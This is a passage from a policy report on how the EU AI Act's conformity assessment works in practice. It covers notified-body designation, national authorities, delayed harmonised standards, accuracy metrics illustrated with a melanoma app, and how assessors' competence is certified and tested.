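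It is also unclear whether the interim power will last until the Act's requirements for AI in products apply on 2 August 2028. Bodies that use the power must apply for designation by 28 January 2028, and the regulation's introductory recitals describe the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If the power ends in January, it will cover only assessments that manufacturers request early and will lapse about six months before the requirements apply. If a body that has applied on time may continue while it waits for a decision, the power could ease the rush in August. The binding article slightly favours the second reading because it sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, while the recital favours the first.

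Bodies that miss the January date can still apply for designation later. The interim power does not cover biometrics, where there is no earlier product notification to build on. If it meets the conditions, the German certifier could start assessing X-ray software under the interim power, but it needs a full designation before it can assess the webcam system.

### Keeping a designation, and losing it

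A notified body may subcontract parts of an assessment or use a subsidiary, but only if the provider agrees. It must make sure that the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, tell the notifying authority and take full responsibility for the work. It must keep its records on the subcontractor's qualifications for five years after the arrangement ends. Notified bodies will probably subcontract often for AI, since a company that audits hospitals' suppliers well may have no one who can test an image classifier against attacks. But Article 31 also requires enough in-house expertise to judge the subcontractor's work, so a notified body can't outsource all of the expertise it needs.

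The notifying authority, or the accreditation body acting for it, monitors the notified body and can demand any relevant document, including the provider's. If it has reason to think the notified body no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate, give the body a chance to respond, and then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The notified body has ten days to tell the providers concerned about the decision. The authority must assess how the failure affects certificates already issued, report to the Commission and the other member states within three months, and order the notified body to suspend or withdraw any certificate it should not have issued.

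When a notified body's designation is withdrawn, its sound certificates can remain valid for nine months if an authority in the provider's country confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body agrees in writing to take over responsibility at once. The new body must finish its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. A similar arrangement applies when a body closes voluntarily, and a body that plans to close must give a year's notice. These arrangements work only if another body has the right codes and spare capacity. In the first years there may be no such body, and an authority that knows this will hesitate to withdraw a designation.

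Under Article 37, the Commission also investigates bodies whose competence is in doubt and can ask the member state to act. If the state does nothing, the Commission can itself suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation. Under the 2008 template, it could only ask. The added power is useful because a national authority that approved a body has a reason to defend its decision.

Article 38 requires the Commission to set up a group in which notified bodies coordinate their work, to keep practice consistent. The authorities have a separate forum, a standing sub-group on notified bodies. In the European Commission's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, the AI Office asks member states to send technical-level representatives to this sub-group. A body outside the EU can do the work of a notified body only if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body meets the requirements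 of Article 31 or an equivalent level of compliance.

### Which countries can notify anyone

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine member states that had named both. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Germany's law followed in July, bringing the number with both authorities to at least ten.

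| Country | Notifying authority under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications |
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government |
| Finland | Two ministries, the transport and communications agency and the medicines agency |
| Germany | The existing authorities for each product law; the information security office for biometrics, for now |
| Hungary | National Accreditation Authority |
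| Ireland | Two ministers, the health products regulator and the communications regulator |
| Italy | Agency for Digital Italy |
| Lithuania | Innovation Agency |
| Malta | Malta Digital Innovation Authority |
| Slovenia | Five authorities, including three ministries |

These choices will affect how strict the system is. Hungary's accreditation authority both accredits and notifies, so the rule that assessors may not take the final decision has to work within a single organisation. In Cyprus, Denmark and Malta, the authorities that approve notified bodies also police AI systems on the market. They will see which certificates prove unreliable, but they will also have approved the bodies that issued them. Finland, Ireland and Slovenia rely on specialist authorities in each sector, which know the products but may each have very few AI experts.

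A named authority is also only a start. It still needs staff, forms, fees and a way to assess applicants.

### Germany's law and its troubled accreditor

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Germany's implementing act, appeared in the official gazette on 28 July. Its main part, the KI-MIG, leaves notification for AI in products with the authorities that already handle each product law, and assessment with whoever already assesses the bodies. For biometrics, the notifying authority will be the market surveillance authority that Germany names under the Cyber Resilience Act. Until then, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) fills that role, and Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, assesses the applicants.

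The German certifier would therefore deal with one authority about X-ray software and another about webcams. Each authority may attach conditions to its permission, limit how long it lasts or reserve the right to revoke it. The permission takes effect only if neither the Commission nor another member state objects. The law also sets up a centre at the Bundesnetzagentur to spread scarce expertise. The centre helps the notifying authorities and DAkkS with complex decisions when they ask.

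DAkkS takes on this work while its future is in dispute. In March 2026 the economy ministry published an outline for reforming German accreditation. Five associations representing testing companies, certifiers, laboratories, engineering firms and skilled trades responded with an emergency programme, the *Sofortprogramm für das Akkreditierungssystem in Deutschland* (TÜV-Verband, VAZ, VDMA, VUP and ZDH, 2026). They cited an auditor's recommendation and asked the ministry to adjust DAkkS's hourly rates as the most efficient way to prevent its insolvency. They also asked for a reform commission to work from June to December, a fixed timetable for each accreditation and a neutral ombudsman for disputes.

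Many of the associations' members pay DAkkS to assess them, which influences some of their demands. They want it to make shorter and less frequent site visits, with fewer assessors, where the risk is low. That may be reasonable for a laboratory that has measured boilers for thirty years, but the first AI certifiers have no track record, and there is no agreed method to check them against. If DAkkS cuts its visits across the board to save money, it will know the least about these new applicants, which need the closest scrutiny.

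Under the Cyber Resilience Act, DAkkS let bodies apply for accreditation before Germany had published an implementing act for that law. Applicants can seek ISO/IEC 17065 for Module B or ISO/IEC 17021-1 for Module H, after agreeing the scope with the BSI at an information session. DAkkS and the BSI were able to build on their existing arrangement for cybersecurity certification, and the BSI supplied an official programme for Module H that needs no further review. The same two organisations are now responsible for biometric AI and can build on this working relationship, but they would still need a comparable programme for AI, with agreed content for the assessors to check.

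### When the first designations could come

When it proposed the 2026 amendments, the European Commission acknowledged delays in designating authorities and conformity assessment bodies. It promised guidelines on the designation procedure and the competences bodies need, but gave no date. The final regulation sets deadlines for some other guidelines but not for these. Without the guidelines, each authority must decide for itself what "suitable" cybersecurity means and how long the interim power lasts.

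Secondary websites disagree on how many bodies have already been designated for AI, but the European Commission keeps the official list. *Article 35* of the AI Act requires it to give each notified body a number and publish an up-to-date list of the bodies and the activities for which each has been notified, which it does through the NANDO database. It is not established that NANDO listed any body for the AI Act by December 2026, and the official record gives little reason to expect one. In July, EU lawmakers cited delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as a reason for changing the Act. A certifier does not gain the power to issue certificates by announcing that it is "ready" for the AI Act, or even that it has applied.

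Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, estimated in May 2026 that designation procedures might begin in early 2027. It argued that they could start only after the necessary EU and national measures were in place, and complained that legislators had left almost two years "largely unused". That timetable would leave less than two years before August 2028 for authorities to designate bodies and for those bodies to assess the devices. Team-NB expected bottlenecks and differences in practice between countries.

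Team-NB's members will have to go through the procedure and would benefit from a lighter one, so its prediction of a "failed implementation" deserves somewhat less weight. Some of what it was waiting for has since arrived, including the EU's codes and Germany's law. The Cyber Resilience Act also shows that accreditation, often the slowest step, can begin before a national law exists. But even if Germany starts somewhat sooner than Team-NB expected, the other countries still have to follow, and the medical device sector has had trouble with this kind of queue before.

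Biometrics has even less time. Its requirements apply from 2 December 2027, less than a year after the start Team-NB expected, and there is no interim power to fall back on. If the standards are late too, a new emotion-recognition system will need assessment by a notified body designated under code AIB 0203. One such body anywhere in the EU would be enough to make assessment possible, but it would have to serve the whole European market.

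## Are there standards for the evaluators to assess against?

Evaluators have standards for only part of what they assess. In October 2026 the EU cited its first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system. An assessor can use it to judge how a company runs its AI work. The standards for judging the AI system itself, on matters such as accuracy and cybersecurity, were still unpublished at the end of July, and it is unclear whether the EU had cited any of them by early December. They will probably describe how to measure a system's performance without setting a minimum level.

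### How a harmonised standard is made

The process starts when the European Commission requests standards, naming the legal provisions that need them and setting deadlines. The Commission sent its first AI request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, and replaced it in 2025 to match the final Act. The Commission lists ten subjects for the standards, from risk management to conformity assessment.

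Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards body. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that the drafters choose their verbs carefully, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where outsiders can comment, and the national bodies vote on it.

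Each draft has an annex, Annex Z, that matches its clauses to articles of the law. Once the EU cites the standard, this annex shows which legal requirements the presumption of conformity covers. Bisconti and Galisai want each clause matched individually, because a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

The Commission then checks the standard against the law. It can hire outside consultants to do this, but in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had decided to review the AI standards with its own staff. The staff will still use the consultants' checklist, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should also concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. EN 18286 fits that last criterion badly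 because it is a quality management standard, so it is about the company, as is Article 17 of the Act, which it supports.

About a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the drafts, and how the standards fitted together. JTC 21 has since planned an overview of how the standards relate to each other and to the Act. The overview will be informative only, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, so following it will give no presumption of conformity.

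If the standard passes the review, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The European Parliament and the member states can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Working without a cited standard

The Act's requirements will apply from their start dates whether or not a standard exists. If a provider has followed a cited standard, an authority that doubts the system must show that it breaks the law. Otherwise the provider has to make its own case that the system complies, and Bisconti and Galisai point out that assessors then get evidence in a different form from each company and have little to compare it against. Without a standard, a notified body that refuses a certificate will also have no agreed text to cite against a provider that disagrees.

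Providers of biometric systems also cannot assess their own systems while standards are missing. EN 18286 does not change this because it covers none of the requirements for the system itself.

As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write common specifications if two conditions hold. First, the Commission must have requested a standard and not received a usable one, for instance because CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline or dealt too weakly with fundamental rights. Second, the EU must not have cited a standard for those requirements or expect to cite one within a reasonable period. A provider that departs from the common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Once the EU cites a standard on the same subject, the Commission must repeal the specifications.

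The first condition has arguably held since 2025, when the original deadlines passed. The second depends on how long a "reasonable period" is, and the Commission has so far been patient. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. It also said it might issue guidance to fill gaps. Guidance would help assessors read the law in the same way, but a provider that followed it would get no presumption of conformity.

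### What was ready by late 2026

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | What the Act asks for | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | Documented procedures for design, testing and monitoring | EN 18286, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | Finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life | Draft |
| Data quality | 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | Draft |
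| Bias | 10 | Checks for harmful bias in the data, and measures against it | Draft |
| Logging | 12 | Automatic records of what the system does | Draft, based on ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency | 13 | Instructions that let users understand the output | Draft |
| Human oversight | 14 | Means for people to monitor and stop the system | Draft |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | An "appropriate" level of both | Draft, prEN 18229-2 |
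| Cybersecurity | 15 | Protection against attacks, such as tampering with training data | Draft |

The drafts in the table were unpublished on 30 July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard and described those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as still to come. Some were much further along than others. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that by late 2025 the logging draft had reached consensus and was a few weeks from its ballot. In January 2026, JTC 21 was still writing the accuracy and robustness draft.

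All of the standards are late. The first target was 30 April 2025, according to Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). By then, the schedule had moved to August, and CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee, who would complete six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in public enquiry could also go straight to publication, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*.

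According to the law firm CMS, several committee members objected that these shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The small group is the more worrying shortcut because it takes decisions away from a large committee on the hardest drafts, where members are most likely to disagree about substance.

Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, blames the delays partly on the size and diversity of JTC 21, which has to reach consensus. The more fundamental reason is that the Commission has asked for standards on subjects where no state of the art exists, so the committee has to develop methods as well as agree on them.

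Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker, but the Commission ruled the obvious candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for Article 17. This management-system standard for AI has a different aim and a different idea of risk. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to other people. A company that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of the paperwork, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity with the Act.

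EN 18286 suggests how long the others may take. It entered public enquiry in late 2025. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The process took about a year, including four months after the vote. At that pace, a draft that entered enquiry in December 2026 would reach the Official Journal around December 2027, just as the requirements for Annex III systems start to apply. Skipping the formal vote would save some time. But EN 18286 may have been one of the easier standards to write, because companies have had quality management systems for decades.

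Product makers also need the AI standards to be compatible with the standards for their own products. Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to request AI standards that are consistent with those for Annex I products, such as lifts and medical devices. Otherwise, a notified body doing a combined assessment could find that a software change is routine under one standard but a new design under the other.

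### Two assessors, one melanoma app

The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this phrase leaves undefined. Its first example is a real app advertised as detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that told everyone they were healthy could score about as well.

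According to the paper, a verdict on accuracy depends on four choices: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, what data to test on, and where to set the pass mark. Each involves a judgement about which errors matter. Plain accuracy, for example, gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight.

These choices can change the verdict on a system. Suppose 200 people in a population of 100,000 have melanoma. An app that never flags anyone is right 99.8% of the time. A second app catches 160 of the 200 cancers and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy people, which is 1,996 false alarms. It is right 98.0% of the time, so an evaluator who judged by accuracy alone would rank it below the app that finds no cancers.

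If an assessor tests the second app, unchanged, at a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have melanoma, and it makes errors at the same rates, its accuracy falls to 94.4%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, rises from 7% to 91% because healthy patients are much less common. The F1 score, a popular metric that combines precision with recall (the share of cancers the app catches), rises from 0.14 to 0.85 out of a maximum of 1.

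| What the assessor measures | Result | Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the general population | 98.0% | 95% | Pass |
| Accuracy among clinic patients | 94.4% | 95% | Fail |
| Recall, if the app replaces dermatologists | 80% | 90% | Fail |
| Recall, if the app supplements visits to a family doctor | 80% | 75% | Pass |
| The same, allowing for chance in the test | 74% at the low end | 75% | Fail |

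All five rows are defensible. The third and fourth follow a distinction drawn by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. They argue that an app that takes over dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologists, while one that adds to ordinary doctors' visits may not need to. The fifth reflects the size of the test, which includes only 200 cancers. A measured recall of 80% is therefore compatible with a true recall anywhere between about 74% and 85%, and a cautious assessor would look at the bottom of that range.

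The assessors could also push the provider in opposite directions. Suppose the provider makes the app more sensitive, so that it catches 95% of cancers but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Its 95% recall passes the 90% mark in the third row, but its accuracy in the general population drops to 90.0%, so it now fails the test in the first row.

Choosing the test data is hard even when everyone agrees about the population. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that developers usually try to keep the same proportions of properties such as sex, age and ethnic group in the test set as in the full data. Doing this for several properties at once requires a very large dataset or some compromise, and the compromise can hide poor results for a combination such as black women. If the data contain several photographs of one patient, the developer also has to decide whether to put them all in the same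 set, either training or test. Keeping them together gives a better idea of how the app will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the types of image.

The planned standard on accuracy is unlikely to settle these questions. It is meant to cover how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to leave the choices about values to providers, and ultimately to enforcement authorities. Bisconti and Galisai, who argue in favour of standards, reach a similar view. They write that a general AI standard can't set one error rate because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose a second layer of sector standards that would add pass marks to the general methods.

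That could work well for melanoma, where biopsies show who had cancer and dermatologists provide a comparison. It would be much harder for hiring tools, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. Which answers count as correct in the test data is therefore a matter of opinion.

### Who should write them

If a technical standard contains choices about whose errors count, it matters who drafts it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society, according to *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. It complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The group argues that the public should be able to read the minutes and learn who employs the experts,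 because the EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. It also wants consultants to name their clients.

The Commission disagrees. It describes standardisation as a "private, independently operating activity" driven by the market and based on consensus. It considers companies' active part reasonable because they are the main users of the standards and have the technical knowledge to write them. It argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect before citation and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also points to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21.

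These two counts are hard to reconcile, though a freelance consultant might be listed as "independent" in one and as a consultancy in the other. Outsiders can't check either count, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliation. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it holds no official statistics. The campaigners have the better argument here, since publishing a list of employers would take little effort and would expose no draft text.

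Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, for *European AI Standards*, which calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance". Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the standards working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment.

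In January 2023, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Small Business Standards started a task group on inclusiveness, which ETUC leads. ETUC's experts also take part in the committee's technical discussions. ANEC, which represents European consumers in standardisation, has people in every working group. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC pressed from the start for clear requirements on consumer protection in EN 18286.

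EU money makes some of this possible. The Commission reports average yearly grants of €1.37 million to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC, for all their standardisation work, not only AI. It also acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such groups to take part. A large company can assign an employee to a committee for years, which is harder for ETUC because its grant has to cover every subject that affects workers.

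The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has taken the campaigners' concerns seriously without endorsing all of them. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), she noted that the court had required access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public may also see minutes, agendas and lists of participants. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026) announced that she had asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made. By then the drafters were due to finish within five weeks, so any change will mostly benefit later standards and revisions.

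### What an assessor can conclude without a pass mark

Suppose the accuracy standard is published as expected, with a process but no thresholds, and a notified body uses it to assess the melanoma app. The body can establish that the provider chose its metrics for stated reasons, tested on data resembling the intended patients, reported results for the relevant groups and met its own pass mark. These findings are useful, and another competent body should be able to confirm them. They show that the provider followed the standard, but whether 80% recall is "appropriate" for a cancer test is a separate judgement.

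A notified body can't avoid that judgement, because it has to decide whether the system meets the Act. But it can rule out some answers without taking a position on values. A pass mark of 95% accuracy is inadequate for the melanoma app, since an app that never finds anything would meet it. The body can also compare the system's results with those of whatever it replaces, and check whether the provider set the pass mark before or after seeing the scores. If it finds no fault with the provider's reasons after these checks, it can accept them, and it should record the metric, test population and pass mark with the certificate. A hospital could then see that the app passed as a supplement to doctors' visits, not as a replacement for dermatologists.

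Some AI systems also give different answers to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai therefore suggest that assessors look for stable measurements under controlled variation instead of identical outputs, and that laboratories report how much their results vary between runs. If recall ranges from 76% to 84% across runs, a single reported figure of 80% does not show that the app stays above a 78% pass mark.

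The effect of such a standard will depend heavily on how the Commission cites it. If Annex Z lists the standard as covering the whole accuracy requirement, a provider that follows the process will be presumed to have an appropriate level of accuracy, even though nobody outside the company has agreed to that level. An authority that disagreed would have to prove that the level was inappropriate. The Commission could avoid this by citing the standard only for measurement and documentation, so that the provider would still have to justify its level of accuracy.

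## How is an AI assessor's competence defined and checked?

A notified body needs staff who can judge, for example, whether 80% recall is good enough for a cancer test. Outsiders can check the staff's competence in three ways. An accreditation body can examine the organisation, including its procedures and staff records. A certifier of persons can examine each assessor, usually with an exam. Or somebody can give the assessors a system with known faults and count how many they find.

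Counting how many deliberately built-in faults an assessor finds gives the most direct evidence of competence, because well-qualified people can still do poor work. It also takes the most work, because someone has to build the faulty systems. The AI Act relies on examining the assessing organisation.

### What the AI Act requires of a notified body's staff

Article 31(10) requires a notified body to work with the highest professional integrity and be competent in the specific field, whether it does the work itself or hires a contractor. Under Article 31(11), it must have the in-house expertise to judge contractors' work. It must also have "permanent availability" of enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, of data and computing, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

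Neither paragraph mentions a degree, a number of years of experience or an exam. If a certifier wants to assess software that detects tumours in X-ray images, "enough" might mean one specialist in medical imaging or five, and the national authority will have to decide. "Permanent availability" probably allows specialists on long-term contracts.

Accredia's *Technical Standards and Accredited Conformity Assessment for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) provides some evidence of how much expertise the work takes. Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, worked with CINI, a consortium of university computer scientists, on three proofs of concept. Two involved medical systems, one that detects melanoma and one that sorts patients with multiple sclerosis into groups. For these, the researchers simulated an assessment against ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report on bias in AI systems,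 and produced a checklist for notified bodies and manufacturers. The third applied ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, to INAIL, Italy's public insurer for workplace accidents.

Accredia concluded that such checks would not be feasible without technical and scientific expertise, and that bodies like CINI would have to supply some of it. Both partners stand to gain from that conclusion, and the study's summary gives no measured results, such as whether two assessors using the checklist reached the same verdict. But the way the study was done supports the conclusion, since a national accreditor turned to university researchers to work out what an assessor should ask. A checklist can pass some of the researchers' knowledge on to a notified body, but an assessor who asks whether the training data represent the patients still has to be able to recognise a bad answer.

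### ISO/IEC 42006 and the auditors of AI management systems

Much more detailed rules exist for a related job. Certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since July 2025. ISO (2025) describes it as a set of additions to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers. Its clauses appear in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation body uses to assess applicants. Each auditor must have:

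- an education equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years

The standard also lists what each auditor must know and what the team must know as a whole. Every auditor must know the basic concepts of AI, the life cycle of AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001 itself and the risks in the client's line of business. The team must collectively know about machine learning methods, data quality, bias and impact assessment, but not every auditor has to. The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the client's management system.

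This division is realistic because few people have all of these skills. It also means that a data protection officer with a year on AI projects can meet the experience rule, and that a team may depend on one member for most of its knowledge of machine learning.

Team leaders normally gain their experience under someone who has already conducted at least three audits to ISO/IEC 42001. Few people have done so because the field is new, so three audits of information security management can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication, apparently until the end of 2027. People learn how to run an audit from that work, but not how to recognise a badly chosen test set.

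An audit team that lacks specialist knowledge can bring in a technical expert. The expert may advise the team but can't act as an auditor, and an auditor must accompany the expert during the audit. If a machine learning researcher serving as the expert notices that the client tested its model on its training data, an auditor still has to understand the point and record the finding. The rules are less clear about whether the expert's time counts towards the length of the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes it, while ISO/IEC 42006 applies its audit times to the audit team "and potential technical experts on site". If the time doesn't count, each day with an expert is an extra cost, which gives certifiers a reason to do without one.

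The length of the audit depends mainly on how many people work in the client's AI roles. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a certifier's guide for clients, gives these figures in auditor days:

| People in AI roles | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Client with several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
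| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

A producer here is a company responsible for the full life cycle, from design to deployment. Contractors and part-time staff count as fractions of a full-time employee. ISO's published contents list shows that the annex on audit time is a mandatory part of the standard. Audit time must cover writing the report as well as examining the company.

A fixed table makes it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering suspiciously short audits. But headcount is a poor measure of how much there is to examine. A ten-person company whose hiring tool screens a million applicants starts from the same five audit days as a ten-person company whose model sorts holiday photos. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certifiers also have to consider complexity and risk, so the hiring company should get a longer audit.

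### Who holds the accreditation, and what their certificates cover

Accreditation bodies in at least five countries do this work. In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for certifiers. India's NABCB has a checklist. Britain's UKAS has finished a pilot programme and still takes applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. Canada's SCC approved its first certifier against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 and then began moving that certifier to the final text, IAF (2025) reported. The Dutch accreditor, RvA, also does this work.

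At least five certifiers hold the accreditation. BSI was the first that UKAS approved, and by March 2026 RvA and ANAB had also accredited it (BSI, 2026). LRQA and ISOQAR also have UKAS accreditation, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). DQS (2026) announced accreditation from ANAB, as did the testing company DEKRA in *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance*. The true number is probably much higher, since UKAS alone had seven certifiers close to completion and another twelve applying during its 2025 pilot.

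In November 2024, eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced accredited certification for four AI services, including Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. The certification and audit are evidence that AWS follows its procedures for managing AI. A hospital can't learn from them how often Transcribe gets drug names wrong, or whether it makes more mistakes with some accents than with others.

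ISO/IEC 42006 guards against this misreading by requiring each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The audit relies on samples of records and interviews, and it can go ahead without the client's source code or raw data if the certifier decides that they aren't needed to audit the management system adequately. The auditors check whether the client has identified its risks, chosen controls and achieved its own objectives, so a client with modest objectives can pass with a mediocre product.

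Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 is not enough for the AI Act's Annex VII procedure, but national authorities could still borrow from the standard's staff rules. The requirement of "at least one year related to AI systems" is modest, but an authority can check it, whereas Article 31 sets no checkable minimum for experience. Authorities should ask more of bodies that examine the AI systems themselves, such as a record of having tested the same kind of model.

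### Certifying the individual assessor

An assessor who holds a personal certificate keeps it when changing employers. ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that issue such certificates, governs how they run exams and decide whom to certify. A separate scheme for each occupation sets out what candidates must know. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 therefore shows that a body examines people properly, but not that the exam is hard or covers the right subjects.

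The 2026 edition of the standard has a new annex that explains how schemes, exams and assessments fit together, according to European Accreditation. Global ACI has given certifiers a 36-month transition period, according to IAS (2026), an American accreditation body.

One of the first accredited credentials for AI auditors still uses the old edition. On 18 August 2026, UKAS extended the accreditation of PECB, a company that trains and certifies professionals, to its ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor certificate. The certificate is about auditing management systems, so PECB (2026) overstated its scope in calling itself the first body that UKAS had accredited to certify people "implementing and auditing AI systems". The exam covers the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, the stages of an audit from preparation to closing, and how to run an audit programme, and a candidate can pass it without ever having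 tested a model.

A competitor, TRECCERT, offers a Lead Auditor certificate that is accredited by ANAB and that it also describes as a world first. These credentials are useful to an employer that needs someone to audit how a company manages its AI. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the evidence that a certifier must hold on each auditor includes a recognised qualification, training records and, where applicable, audits that another qualified auditor has watched. The credentials give a notified body very little evidence that someone can find out why an X-ray classifier misses small tumours. A certificate for that job would need a practical exam in which the candidate gets a model and some data and has to find what is wrong.

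### Testing the assessors

Laboratories already take practical exams of this kind, known as proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same item, or identical samples, to several laboratories. Each laboratory measures it by its usual method without seeing the others' results. The organiser compares each result with a reference value, which may come from a more precise measurement or the participants' consensus. ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where such comparisons are available and appropriate.

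The usual score is the z-score, which is the laboratory's result minus the reference value, divided by the standard deviation the organiser considers acceptable. Suppose a boiler's efficiency is 92% and the acceptable standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points. A laboratory that reports 92.4% has a z-score of 0.8, which is fine, while one that reports 94% has a z-score of 4. Scores beyond 2 in either direction are a warning, and scores beyond 3 mean the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

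An organiser could do the same with an app that detects melanoma. In the simplest version, the organiser would send every laboratory the same frozen copy of the app and the same photographs. If the app always gives the same answer to the same photograph, every laboratory should report the same recall, and one that doesn't has made a mistake in running the software or counting the results. The test is useful for catching these mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a laboratory can make the hard choices about data and metrics, because the organiser has already made them.

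A harder version would supply only the app and a description of the intended patients, and let each laboratory collect its own photographs. Chance would then have a large effect on the results. If the app's true recall is 80% and a laboratory tests it on 200 cancers, the standard deviation from chance alone is about 2.8 percentage points. A reported recall of 71% gives a z-score of about −3.2 and calls for an investigation. With only 50 cancers, the standard deviation rises to 5.7 points and the same 71% gives a z-score of −1.6, which is unremarkable, so small tests would let careless laboratories pass.

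Agreement between laboratories also proves little if they all make the same mistake. If they all download the same public set of photographs, mostly of light-skinned patients, they may all report a score of 80% and miss that the app fails on dark skin. An organiser can test for shared mistakes by planting faults. It could train one copy of the app to rely on the rulers that dermatologists place beside suspicious moles, weaken another on dark skin and leave a third unchanged. Each laboratory would then get one score for the planted faults it found and another for the faults it reported in the unchanged copy. The second score is necessary because a laboratory could otherwise get full marks by reporting every possible fault in every copy.

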